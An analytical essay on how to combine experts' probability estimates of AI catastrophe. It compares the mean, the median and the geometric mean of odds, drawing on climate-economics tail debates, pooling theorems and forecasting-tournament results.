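People are often reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Carlsmith discusses this bias and offers a three-step version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He doubts that the shorter version removes much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also regards the six-step product as a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true.

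Bates's model has the same weakness, although reducing it to four steps by merging those that overlapped made little difference to the geometric mean of odds. Very low products became less common, but one low answer could still make a product small.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to survival. Carlsmith's version requires six things to happen before there is a catastrophe, but one could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each step has a probability of 60%, the first chain gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 4.7% chance of survival. With enough disagreement about the steps, the same simulation run on the second chain would imply that we probably live in a high-risk world.

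The author agreed that the structure of the model needed separate study and wrote a second essay about it. In that essay's model, the outcome depends on whether catastrophe or progress on alignment comes first. This change lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The author used the average probability for each step and noted that random draws would have made no difference. So changing the structure lowered the mean, which resampling the answers had not done.

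### The humble cosmologist

Other sceptics of single numbers worry that a mean can produce an alarming forecast from ignorance. In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a humble cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its creators will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, but eventually agrees to spread the probability evenly over 100 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude gets 1%, from a risk between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ up to a risk between 10% and 100%. A few days later, the headline is that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, which is the mean of that distribution.

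The journalist's calculation is correct. If the weight is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a and 1, then

mean = (1 − a) / ln(1/a)

For a = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the mean is 0.43%, or 1 in 230, and the median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The highest band has 1% of the weight but contributes 90% of the mean.

The cosmologist objects that a risk of 1 in 230 is far above almost every value in the distribution. The journalist replies that anyone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is at least 10% must accept an overall risk of at least 0.1%. But suppose the cosmologist could use a device that would certainly prevent a shutdown and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The mean implies that the cosmologist should use it, which seems absurd.

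One explanation is that the cosmologist never really believed there was a 1% chance of such a high risk. The mean of an even spread over orders of magnitude depends on where the scale stops, even though such a spread looks like a neutral way to express ignorance. Extending the scale down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ lowers the mean to 0.043%, and stopping at 10⁻¹⁰ raises it to 4.3%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics for an unknown probability, has a mean of 50%.

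Estimates of AI catastrophe can depend on a small credence in the same way. Suppose someone gives 5% credence to a model in which catastrophe is almost certain, 70% to a model with a 1% risk and 25% to a model with a one-in-a-trillion risk. The mean is 5.7%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the first model. Raising the third model's risk to one in a million would barely change the mean, but raising the credence in the first model from 5% to 10% would nearly double it. The 5.7% is therefore only as reliable as the person's reasons for giving the first model 5% rather than 1% or 10%.

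## The case for the mean, and whether heavy tails defeat it

The cosmologist's 1 in 230 and the 5.7% from the three models are both means. Anyone who accepts the weights behind them must also accept the means, which follow from those weights by a basic rule of probability.

### Why doubts about a probability average out

Two bags hold 100 balls each, with 1 red ball in the first and 27 in the second. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and then draws a ball from it. All 200 balls are equally likely to come out and 28 of them are red, so the chance of a red ball is 14%, although neither bag contains 14 red balls.

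The general rule is the law of total probability. Let q be the probability of catastrophe that a person would adopt if they knew how dangerous AI really is, and let the density f(q) describe their present doubts about q. If they learned the value of q, their probability of catastrophe would be q. Until then, it is

P(catastrophe) = ∫ q f(q) dq = mean of q

The rest of the density does not affect the probability of human extinction, because extinction can happen only once. It would matter if the event could happen repeatedly. If the first ball is red and goes back into its bag, the chance that a second draw from that bag is also red rises to 26%. For a bag known to hold 14 red balls, it would stay at 14%.

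The same averaging applies to a one-off choice. Suppose an action has a payoff of u₁ if the catastrophe happens and u₀ if it does not. For a given q, the expected payoff is q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₀. Averaging over f(q) and writing m for the mean of q gives

expected payoff = m × u₁ + (1 − m) × u₀

Two people with the same mean and the same payoffs should therefore make the same choice, even if one is sure of the risk and the other has almost no idea. (Repeated choices, and payoffs that are not linear in the probability, are a different matter.)

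For the panel of ten, suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units and a safeguard that rules it out costs 60. Only the experts who answered 10%, 30% and 90% would buy it. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the safeguard gains 79.6 units on average, which is the mean expected loss of 139.6 minus the cost of 60. It gains 40, 240 or 840 units if one of those three is right, and loses at most 60 if one of the other seven is. Someone who used the median of 2% would put the expected loss at 20 and reject the safeguard.

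People routinely pay to avoid losses that probably won't happen. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything with a probability of up to 5% "extremely unlikely", a category that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes.

### From one person's doubts to a panel

The safeguard example gives each expert a one-in-ten chance of being right. The law of total probability does not supply these weights, so the reader has to choose them. Genest and McConway (1990) review several rival interpretations of such weights in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*. The argument works under the interpretation that an expert's weight is the reader's probability that this expert's view is the one to adopt.

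The linear pool also has a more formal defence. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the early work on how to merge expert opinions, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out its best-known theorem. It starts from two requirements:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
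- If all the experts hold the same opinions, the pool matches them.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements for every possible set of opinions.

For example, one expert gives extinction 2% and permanent disempowerment 8%, and another gives them 20% and 10%. The averages are 11% and 9%, which add up to 20%. The experts' totals for "either outcome" are 10% and 30%, which also average 20%. Survey organisers who average the estimates therefore can't change the pooled answer by splitting an outcome in two or adding another question.

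The drawback is that each expert must have the same weight for every event, because the pooled probabilities may not add up if the weights differ between events. This rules out trusting an engineer more on whether a system will work and a political scientist more on whether governments will regulate it, even though that would be natural.

Linear pooling can also lose a judgment that all the experts share. Suppose two experts consider two events independent. One gives each event a 10% chance, so the chance of both is 1%. The other gives each a 90% chance, so the chance of both is 81%. The linear pool gives each event 50% and the pair 41%, although independence would require 25%. Dietrich and List note that many other pooling rules have the same defect, and they doubt that a good rule must preserve every such agreement. For a reader who doesn't know which expert to believe, 41% is correct,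 because if the first event happens, that is evidence for the expert who said 90%, which makes the second event more likely.

A more common complaint is that an average of experts may be a number none of them believes, such as the 10% midpoint between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Dietrich and List distinguish between a consensus, in which every member of a group adopts the pooled opinion, and a compromise, in which members keep their own opinions and use the pooled one only when they act for the group. The complaint is fair if someone presents the mean as a consensus, for instance by writing that "experts believe the risk is 10%". It is weaker when a government must make one decision and cannot tell which side is right. The 10% is then the government's own probability, just as 14% is the right probability for the bags.

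### Experts as rival theories or as separate witnesses

The bags represent rival theories, only one of which is true. But experts may instead have each seen part of the evidence, in which case averaging their answers wastes information.

Suppose two inspectors start from the same records of ten machines, one of which failed. Each then tests ten more machines, finds no failures, and estimates the failure rate at 1 in 20, or 5%. If they tested different machines, the combined evidence is 1 failure in 30, or 3.3%. The average of their estimates, 5%, is too high because it counts the original records twice. If they tested the same ten machines, 5% is correct.

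This is why averages of good forecasts tend to be underconfident. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts, called a linear pool, is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities. For a calibrated forecaster, the percentile at which the true value falls is evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's percentile is the weighted average of the forecasters' percentiles, so it varies less. With two equally weighted forecasters whose percentiles are uncorrelated, the variance falls to 1/24. The true value then falls near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, so the distribution is too wide.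 Gneiting and Ranjan add that this extra width partly explains why linear pools do well in practice, where individual forecasts are often overconfident.

The usual remedy is to make the average more extreme, but it is unclear which direction that would be for AI catastrophe. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) measure extremeness from the probability everyone would start with before seeing any particular evidence. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Experts on AI have no agreed starting point. A correction would push the panel's 14% up if its experts had all started from 1%, but down if they had all started from 50%.

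The experts share a great deal of evidence, which weakens the case for any correction. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information makes the best adjustment smaller and can even reverse it. They tested their method on loan defaults and defective used cars. They could fit it to many known outcomes there, but nobody can do that for extinction.

Climate economists had a similar argument about whether to treat studies as theories or as witnesses. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gave equal credibility to 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their 95th percentiles averaged 7°C, from which he inferred a 5% chance of at least that much warming.

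Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that studies with independent data should narrow the range. He gave the example of estimating a mean from 10 observations and from another 10,000. His upper limits for the error are about 0.70 and 0.02, which average 0.36, but combining all the observations gives 0.02. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted the point in principle but replied that most of the 22 studies were different models, not repeated observations from one model. The median of the studies' 95th percentiles was 6.4°C, and he found the chance of exceeding it disturbing even if the true figure was 2% instead of 5%.

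Experts on AI catastrophe look more like Weitzman's models than Nordhaus's observations, because they have read much of the same material and disagree mainly about how to interpret it. Averaging is a reasonable response to that kind of disagreement, provided the reader has no grounds for preferring some interpretations over others.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's paper is better known for a result about heavy tails, the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Weitzman assumes that the value of an extra unit, the marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone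 whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level.

Let Y be the logarithm of C, and let β discount the future. The amount worth giving up today is

β × mean of C^(−η) = β × mean of e^(−ηY)

If Y has a Normal distribution with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the result is finite:

β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Weitzman shows that if they start from a standard prior that expresses little knowledge of s, their uncertainty about Y follows a Student-t distribution. Its tails shrink only as a power of Y, while marginal utility grows exponentially as Y falls. Suppose η is 2 and the tail shrinks as |y|^(−10). Ignoring constants, the product of the two is about 0.05 at y = −10, 23,000 at −20 and 200 billion at −30. The mean is therefore infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of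 them makes the mean finite.

Taken literally, this means that people should give up everything they have to make the future slightly safer, which Weitzman did not recommend. He capped the loss with a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life (the price people implicitly put on small changes in the risk of death), but applied to civilisation as a whole. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on this parameter, which nobody knows how to set. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change is not credible unless it includes outcomes very far into the tail.

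### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus agreed that extreme events deserve attention but argued that heavy tails alone do not produce an infinite loss. In his simplified version, the density of future consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail. Utility is proportional to −c^(1−η), with η above 1. Their product is proportional to c^(k+1−η), and its integral down to zero is finite only if

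η < k + 2

Expected utility is finite when k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but minus infinity when k = 1 and η = 3.5. So the theorem requires both a very heavy tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus considers that second assumption unrealistic. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under such a utility function, people should pay it even if the chance of a fatal impact is 10^(−1,000,000). In reality, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is too expensive. He also points out that the theorem includes no policy choice. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes make the expected loss enormous without affecting what anyone should do.

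He then looked for a heavy enough tail in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of the tail exponent range from about 2.3 for the most extreme falls to 4.5. For an exponent of 3, he says that η would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite. That threshold appears to be one too high, because his exponent describes the cumulative distribution and his k describes the density. The corrected threshold is 3, which is still above the η of 2 in his climate model. For an exponent of 2.3, however, the threshold is only slightly above 2.

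Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where the theorem applied. He still listed asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the other possible disasters that justify careful attention to tails.

### Testing for an infinite mean

A finite sample always has a finite average, so you can't tell from the average whether the true mean is infinite. Anthoff and Tol instead estimated the tail index, which is the exponent α of a power-law tail. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. A power-law tail is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales, so an analyst can estimate α from the largest observations.

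They ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each with randomly varied inputs. The table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates of the tail index of the social cost of carbon, for three rates of time preference and a risk aversion of 1.

| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

DICE and PAGE have finite means and variances at every discount rate. FUND has an infinite mean at the two lower rates, which give more weight to damage in the distant future. The structure of the models explains much of the difference. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, and the damage can use up all of it, whereas DICE only reduces consumption by a proportion. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its uncertain inputs have fixed upper and lower limits.

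For 2,786 published estimates, the tail index was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.34. The variance is therefore probably infinite, and the mean may be too. Anthoff and Tol advise policymakers against using a mean or variance when such a test suggests it does not exist.

### A mean of probabilities cannot be infinite

None of this can happen to a mean of probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the density. The variance is also finite, at most m(1 − m) for a mean of m.

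The limit also restricts how much any one expert can affect the mean. If one expert among n changes their answer from 0% to 100%, the mean rises by 1/n, the largest change a single answer can cause. That is 10 percentage points in a panel of ten, but only 0.08 points among the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' undated question. In Tol's carbon data, by contrast, one estimate out of 5,905 added about $18,000 to the mean. One answer among 5,905 probabilities could add at most 0.017 points.

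Sample means of probabilities also converge quickly to the population mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of 1,321 randomly sampled answers has less than a 0.3% chance of being more than five percentage points from the population mean. This holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, however skewed. Heavy tails therefore don't make the mean of p(doom) estimates meaningless, at least not in the way that the mean of a carbon cost can be.

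The main problem with the mean is skew, which is serious in a small panel. The 90% answer accounts for 64% of the panel's mean, and removing it lowers the mean from 14.0% to 5.5%. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the mean, runs from −4% to 32%.

Even that interval is misleading, because it suggests a smooth range of error around 14%. If an analyst repeatedly draws ten answers at random from the panel, with replacement, 35% of the draws leave out the expert who answered 90%, and their means average 5.5%. Another 39% include that expert once and average 14%. The remaining 26% include the expert at least twice and average 22% or more. The panel's mean therefore depends mostly on how many people like this expert the organisers happened to invite.

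With 1,321 respondents, no single answer has much effect on the mean, but the proportion of very worried people still does. Suppose 5% of a large population would answer 90% and everyone else would answer 5%. The population's mean is then 9.3%. If the worried people are twice as likely to return the questionnaire, the survey's mean will be about 13.1%, however large the sample. The median is 5% in both cases.

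But dropping the 90% answer as an outlier would mean giving that expert no chance of being right. A reader who thinks a tenth of the weight is too much can choose a smaller weight and state it. If this expert gets 1% of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the mean is 6.4%.

### Where heavy tails return

Heavy tails can reappear when an analyst converts the probabilities into a quantity with no upper limit. Odds are the simplest case, because they approach infinity as a probability approaches 100%. If a probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the odds exceed x is 1/(1 + x). That tail has an index of 1, so the mean of the odds is infinite, although the mean of p is 50%.

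If a probability follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, its odds have a tail index of b. The distribution fitted earlier to AI Impacts' undated question had b = 1.3, so its odds have a finite mean but infinite variance. The panel's b was 0.43, so even the mean of the odds is infinite.

The plain average of the panel's ten odds is 0.96, which corresponds to a probability of 49%. If the most worried expert moves from 90% to 99.9%, the average of the odds rises to 100, or a probability of 99%. The ordinary mean of the probabilities rises only from 14% to 15%.

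A single answer can also move the average of log-odds without limit. If the panel's lowest answer falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds drops from 0.9% to 0.23%. The mean of the log-odds is still finite for most ordinary densities. It becomes infinite only if the density puts substantial weight on extremely small or large odds. For example, the mean is minus infinity if the chance that p is below 10^(−x) is 1/x for every x above 1.

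The most important case is a probability multiplied by a loss. If the probability p and the size of the loss L are independent, then

mean of p × L = (mean of p) × (mean of L)

A loss with a tail index of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so the expected loss is infinite for any mean probability above zero. The loss has an upper limit if one counts only deaths among people alive today, but it may have none if one counts all future generations or uses a utility function like Weitzman's. Replacing the panel's mean of 14% with its median of 2% would not solve this problem, because 2% of an infinite loss is still infinite. The analyst would have to limit the loss, as Weitzman did, or use a decision rule that doesn't rely on expected values.

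## The case for the median or the geometric mean of odds

An infinite loss is a problem whichever summary an analyst chooses. But in a small panel, one expert's answer can account for most of the mean. The median and the geometric mean of odds both limit the effect of a single high answer, in different ways.

### The median

Some survey answers are careless. Participants in the 2022 tournament recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and another who forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Other answers may not be estimates, since a respondent with no idea may write 50%. If nine experts answer 0.1% and a tenth writes 50% for that reason, the mean is 5.1%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.2% and the median is 0.1%.

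Even if four of ten answers are nonsense, the median stays within the range of the other six. It is also hard to manipulate. The panel member who answered 90% cannot raise the median by answering 99%, and could lower it only by answering less than 3%. This resistance is useful when respondents know that journalists and governments will quote the result.

The median also avoids the choice between probabilities and log-odds, because the middle expert is the same on both scales. (With an even number of answers, the midpoint still depends a little on the scale. Halfway between 1% and 3% is 2% in percentages and 1.7% in log-odds.)

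The median's drawback is that most of the answers hardly affect it. If the panel's four most worried members changed their answers to 99%, the mean would rise to 40% but the median would stay at 2%. The median can also jump when few answers are near the middle. If the expert who answered 3% moved to 0.5%, the median would fall from 2% to 0.75%.

The median also does not help when something biases most respondents at once. In a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the question was asked.

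### Ratios and shared evidence

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds object that the mean hides large disagreements about small probabilities. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10%, and an insider with much better information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is 5.05%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the mean would be 5.005%, so a tenfold change in the better-informed estimate would barely change it. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

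Their main theoretical argument is a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if the result is the same whether the experts update on shared evidence before the analyst pools their answers, or the analyst pools first and then updates. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the catastrophe will happen than if it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by L. If all the experts agree on L, then

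(Lo₁ × Lo₂ × … × Loₙ)^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the estimates are updated before or after they are pooled. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, only geometric pools have this property.

For example, two experts start at 1% and 20%, then both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises their probabilities to 9.2% and 71.4%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 33.4% whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 40.3% if the experts update first, but 54.0% if the analyst first averages their estimates to 10.5% and then updates.

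Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the experts should not keep equal weights after the evidence comes in. The evidence was more probable on the second expert's view than on the first's, by a ratio of 2.8 to 1.09. If the two were equally likely to be right beforehand, the second expert should now have a weight of 72% and the first 28%. The weighted mean of their updated estimates, 71.4% and 9.2%, is then 54.0%, the same figure as averaging before updating. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent as long as the weights also change with the evidence.

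Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found another argument that connects pooling rules to ways of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better for both scores.

Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Someone who copies one of them at random has an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Forecasting the arithmetic mean, 30%, lowers these scores to 0.49 and 0.09. No other forecast guarantees an improvement as large as this 0.04. For the log score, the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25%, guarantees the largest improvement, about 0.11. It lowers the expected score from 1.498 to 1.386 if the event happens and from 0.399 to 0.288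 if it does not.

The log score penalises a confident mistake without limit, so a forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. The geometric mean of odds is therefore a natural choice for someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, though someone who would round both to zero has less reason to use it.

### Answers close to zero

The same dependence on ratios makes the geometric mean of odds very sensitive to estimates near zero. The table shows how the three summaries change when members of the panel of ten revise their estimates.

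| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Lowest answer becomes one in a trillion | 14.0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0% | 14.0% | 2% | 0% |
| Highest answer becomes 99.9% | 15.0% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Four highest answers become 99% | 40.1% | 2% | 7.6% |
| 3% becomes 0.5% | 13.7% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

With ten experts, multiplying one expert's odds by ten multiplies the pooled odds by 1.26, wherever that expert started. The rule treats the two ends of the scale alike, but in surveys of AI risk people are much more likely to answer one in a million than 99.9999%. In practice, the low answers therefore have the most leverage. (This is also why Bates's simulation gave a figure as low as 1.6%.)

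A large sample solves only part of the problem. If one of 1,321 respondents changed their estimate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the pooled odds would fall by only 1%, but a single answer of 0% would make the pooled odds zero. The 2022 tournament had seven answers of 0%, so the plain geometric mean of odds for all its participants is zero.

Dropping the zeros removes the most sceptical people. If the lowest member of the panel answered 0% and the analyst dropped that answer, the result would be 2.4%, up from the original 0.9%. Replacing the zero with one in a billion gives 0.45%, and replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives 0.11%. If one expert answers 0% and another answers 100%, the formula has no value. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, set the result to 50% in such cases, which is purely a convention.

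Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds for risks that depend heavily on judgement. The method works especially well for its forecasts of whether, within the next decade, an alien invasion will kill more than a million people in a year. Three forecasters gave probabilities of 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.00014%, close to the median of 0.0001%. The arithmetic mean is about 0.033%, some 240 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate.

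The group's forecast of whether someone will shut down a simulated universe shows the risk. The answers were 3%, 1%, 0.1% and less than 0.001%, which pooled to 0.13%. One forecaster commented, "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros." Adding three more zeros to the lowest answer would cut the pooled figure to about 0.02%, even if nobody had learned anything new.

### In defence of the arithmetic mean

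The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the geometric mean of odds breaks a basic rule of probability, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. If exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two, then by symmetry each event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. The median does worse, with 25% for each and a total of 75%.

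An analyst can rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%. But then the figure for A depends on whether the survey also asked about B and C, which doesn't happen with a linear pool.

The essay also disputes the idea that an extreme answer must rest on strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert's number is closer to 50%, but only that number requires remarkable knowledge of the coin.

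The geometric mean of odds can look even worse when it is used to make decisions. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain gain of 10 units and a gamble that pays 500,000 units with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at one in a billion. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the gamble is worth about 25,000 units. If the probability is instead set to the geometric mean of odds, the gamble is worth only about 5 units, so the person would turn it down.

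Other examples favour the opposite conclusion. In one, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is a more sensible 1 in 20 million.

But suppose the question is whether, within a year, someone will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people judge from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The ten numbers are the same as before, but now the tenth person's estimate is the one to believe.

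No formula can tell these cases apart from the numbers alone. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out what has to be true for each rule to give exactly the right answer:

- Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which.
- Multiplying the odds is right when the experts all start from 50% and have independent evidence.
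- The geometric mean of odds is right for two such experts if each reports log-odds twice as large as the evidence justifies.

If two experts answer 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55%, multiplying their odds gives 63%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 57%. Multiplying the odds is correct if the experts start from even odds and have independent evidence. For ten such experts, the geometric mean of odds would be exact if each overstated their log odds tenfold, which seems a strange assumption to make about a survey.

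The geometric mean of odds can also do better when experts share their evidence. A comment below *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which well-calibrated experts follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from people who followed the news for longer, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence is more accurate. For AI catastrophe, the argument depends on whether the people who answer one in a million know more than the others or merely started from a lower number.

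### Extremizing

Both kinds of average lie between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer may lie outside that range. In another example from the essay, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, which makes 9 to 1 together, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10%, the same answers of 25% would mean each had found evidence *for* the event, and the combined probability should be 50%.

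Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from the starting point. If b is the log-odds of the starting point and d is the extremizing factor, then

pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

With d = 2, the formula gives the right answer in both versions of the example. Analysts often set b to zero, which assumes a starting point of 50%.

Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons to extremize. Each forecaster has only part of the group's information, and errors near the ends of the probability scale tend to push answers towards the middle. Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested the method on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92, but they could find it only after the outcomes were known.

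Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that does not depend on hindsight. They imagined an adversary who chooses what each expert knows to make the pooled estimate as bad as possible, restricted only in that extra experts bring diminishing amounts of new information. For large groups, the factor that does best in the worst case is about 1.73. Their theorem is about estimates of quantities, so applying it to log-odds is a further assumption.

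The restriction can also fail. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players each say, based only on their own card, that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. No average or extremizing factor could turn two estimates of 50% into 100%.

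For the panel of ten, the starting point matters more than the factor. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 lowers the geometric mean of odds from 0.9% to 0.03% when the starting point is 50%, but raises it to 4.3% when the starting point is 0.1%.

### Tests on resolved questions

The forecasting site Metaculus provides one of the largest comparisons. The table covers 899 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by 2021. The weighted rows favor forecasters who had updated recently, as the site did for the median it displayed.

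| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, unweighted | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Median, unweighted | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Geometric mean of odds, unweighted | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Mean, weighted | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median, weighted | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds, weighted | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean, weighted and extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, weighted and extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

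The geometric mean of odds does better than the median, which does better than the mean, with or without weights. But weighting improves the mean's log score by 0.047, about twice as much as switching from the weighted mean to the weighted geometric mean of odds.

Extremizing also narrows the gap between the two from 0.022 to 0.005. This suggests the geometric mean of odds did well largely because it is usually more extreme than the mean and these forecasters were too cautious. The analyst chose both factors with hindsight, and an earlier test with a factor of 2.5 gave a worse log score than no extremizing. The forecasters were also much less underconfident from 2020 onwards, so a factor that suited the older questions may be too large for new ones.

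Satopää and colleagues likewise found that the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median even without extremizing. In a 1978 experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, Seaver found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean of odds. The individual answers all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

In a recent test, Peng and colleagues combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of AI models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world events. The mean scored at least as well as both models in 65.7% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for the geometric mean of odds. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the Brier score of the best single model in the comparison for 33.5% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for the mean. When the researchers fitted weights to a random half of the questions and tested them on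 the other half, the pooled forecast scored at least as well as both models in 95.7% of pairs with linear pooling and 91.2% with log-odds pooling.

Douven (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 15 language models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. He fitted two learned pooling methods to 160 questions and tested them on 94 others that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Both methods beat the mean, the median, the geometric mean of odds and every individual model. The simpler method, a logistic regression, did about as well as the other, a neural network.

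*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the mean's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the individual forecasts' Brier scores, and that the same argument does not work for the geometric mean of odds. But one uninformative answer can distort the mean more than the geometric mean of odds. If four forecasts are 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean drops by 9 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by only 4.

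### A question nobody can score in time

These results are weak evidence about how to pool estimates of human extinction. When individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by no more than three percentage points, but for the panel of ten they differ by 13. The Metaculus data contained only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so the test could not show what happens when someone answers one in a trillion or zero.

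Comparing forecasts of rare events also requires far more data. If the true probability of some kind of event is 2%, the expected difference in Brier score between a forecast of 2% and one of 0.9% is only 0.00012 per event. It would take about 2,600 independent events for that difference to reach two standard errors. The weights that helped so much in the tests would also require a record of similar events, which doesn't exist for extinction.

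Short-term questions are an imperfect test of rules for pooling extinction forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have known outcomes, and these cover topics such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. A rule that pools those forecasts well may still do badly with one-in-a-million estimates of extinction risk.

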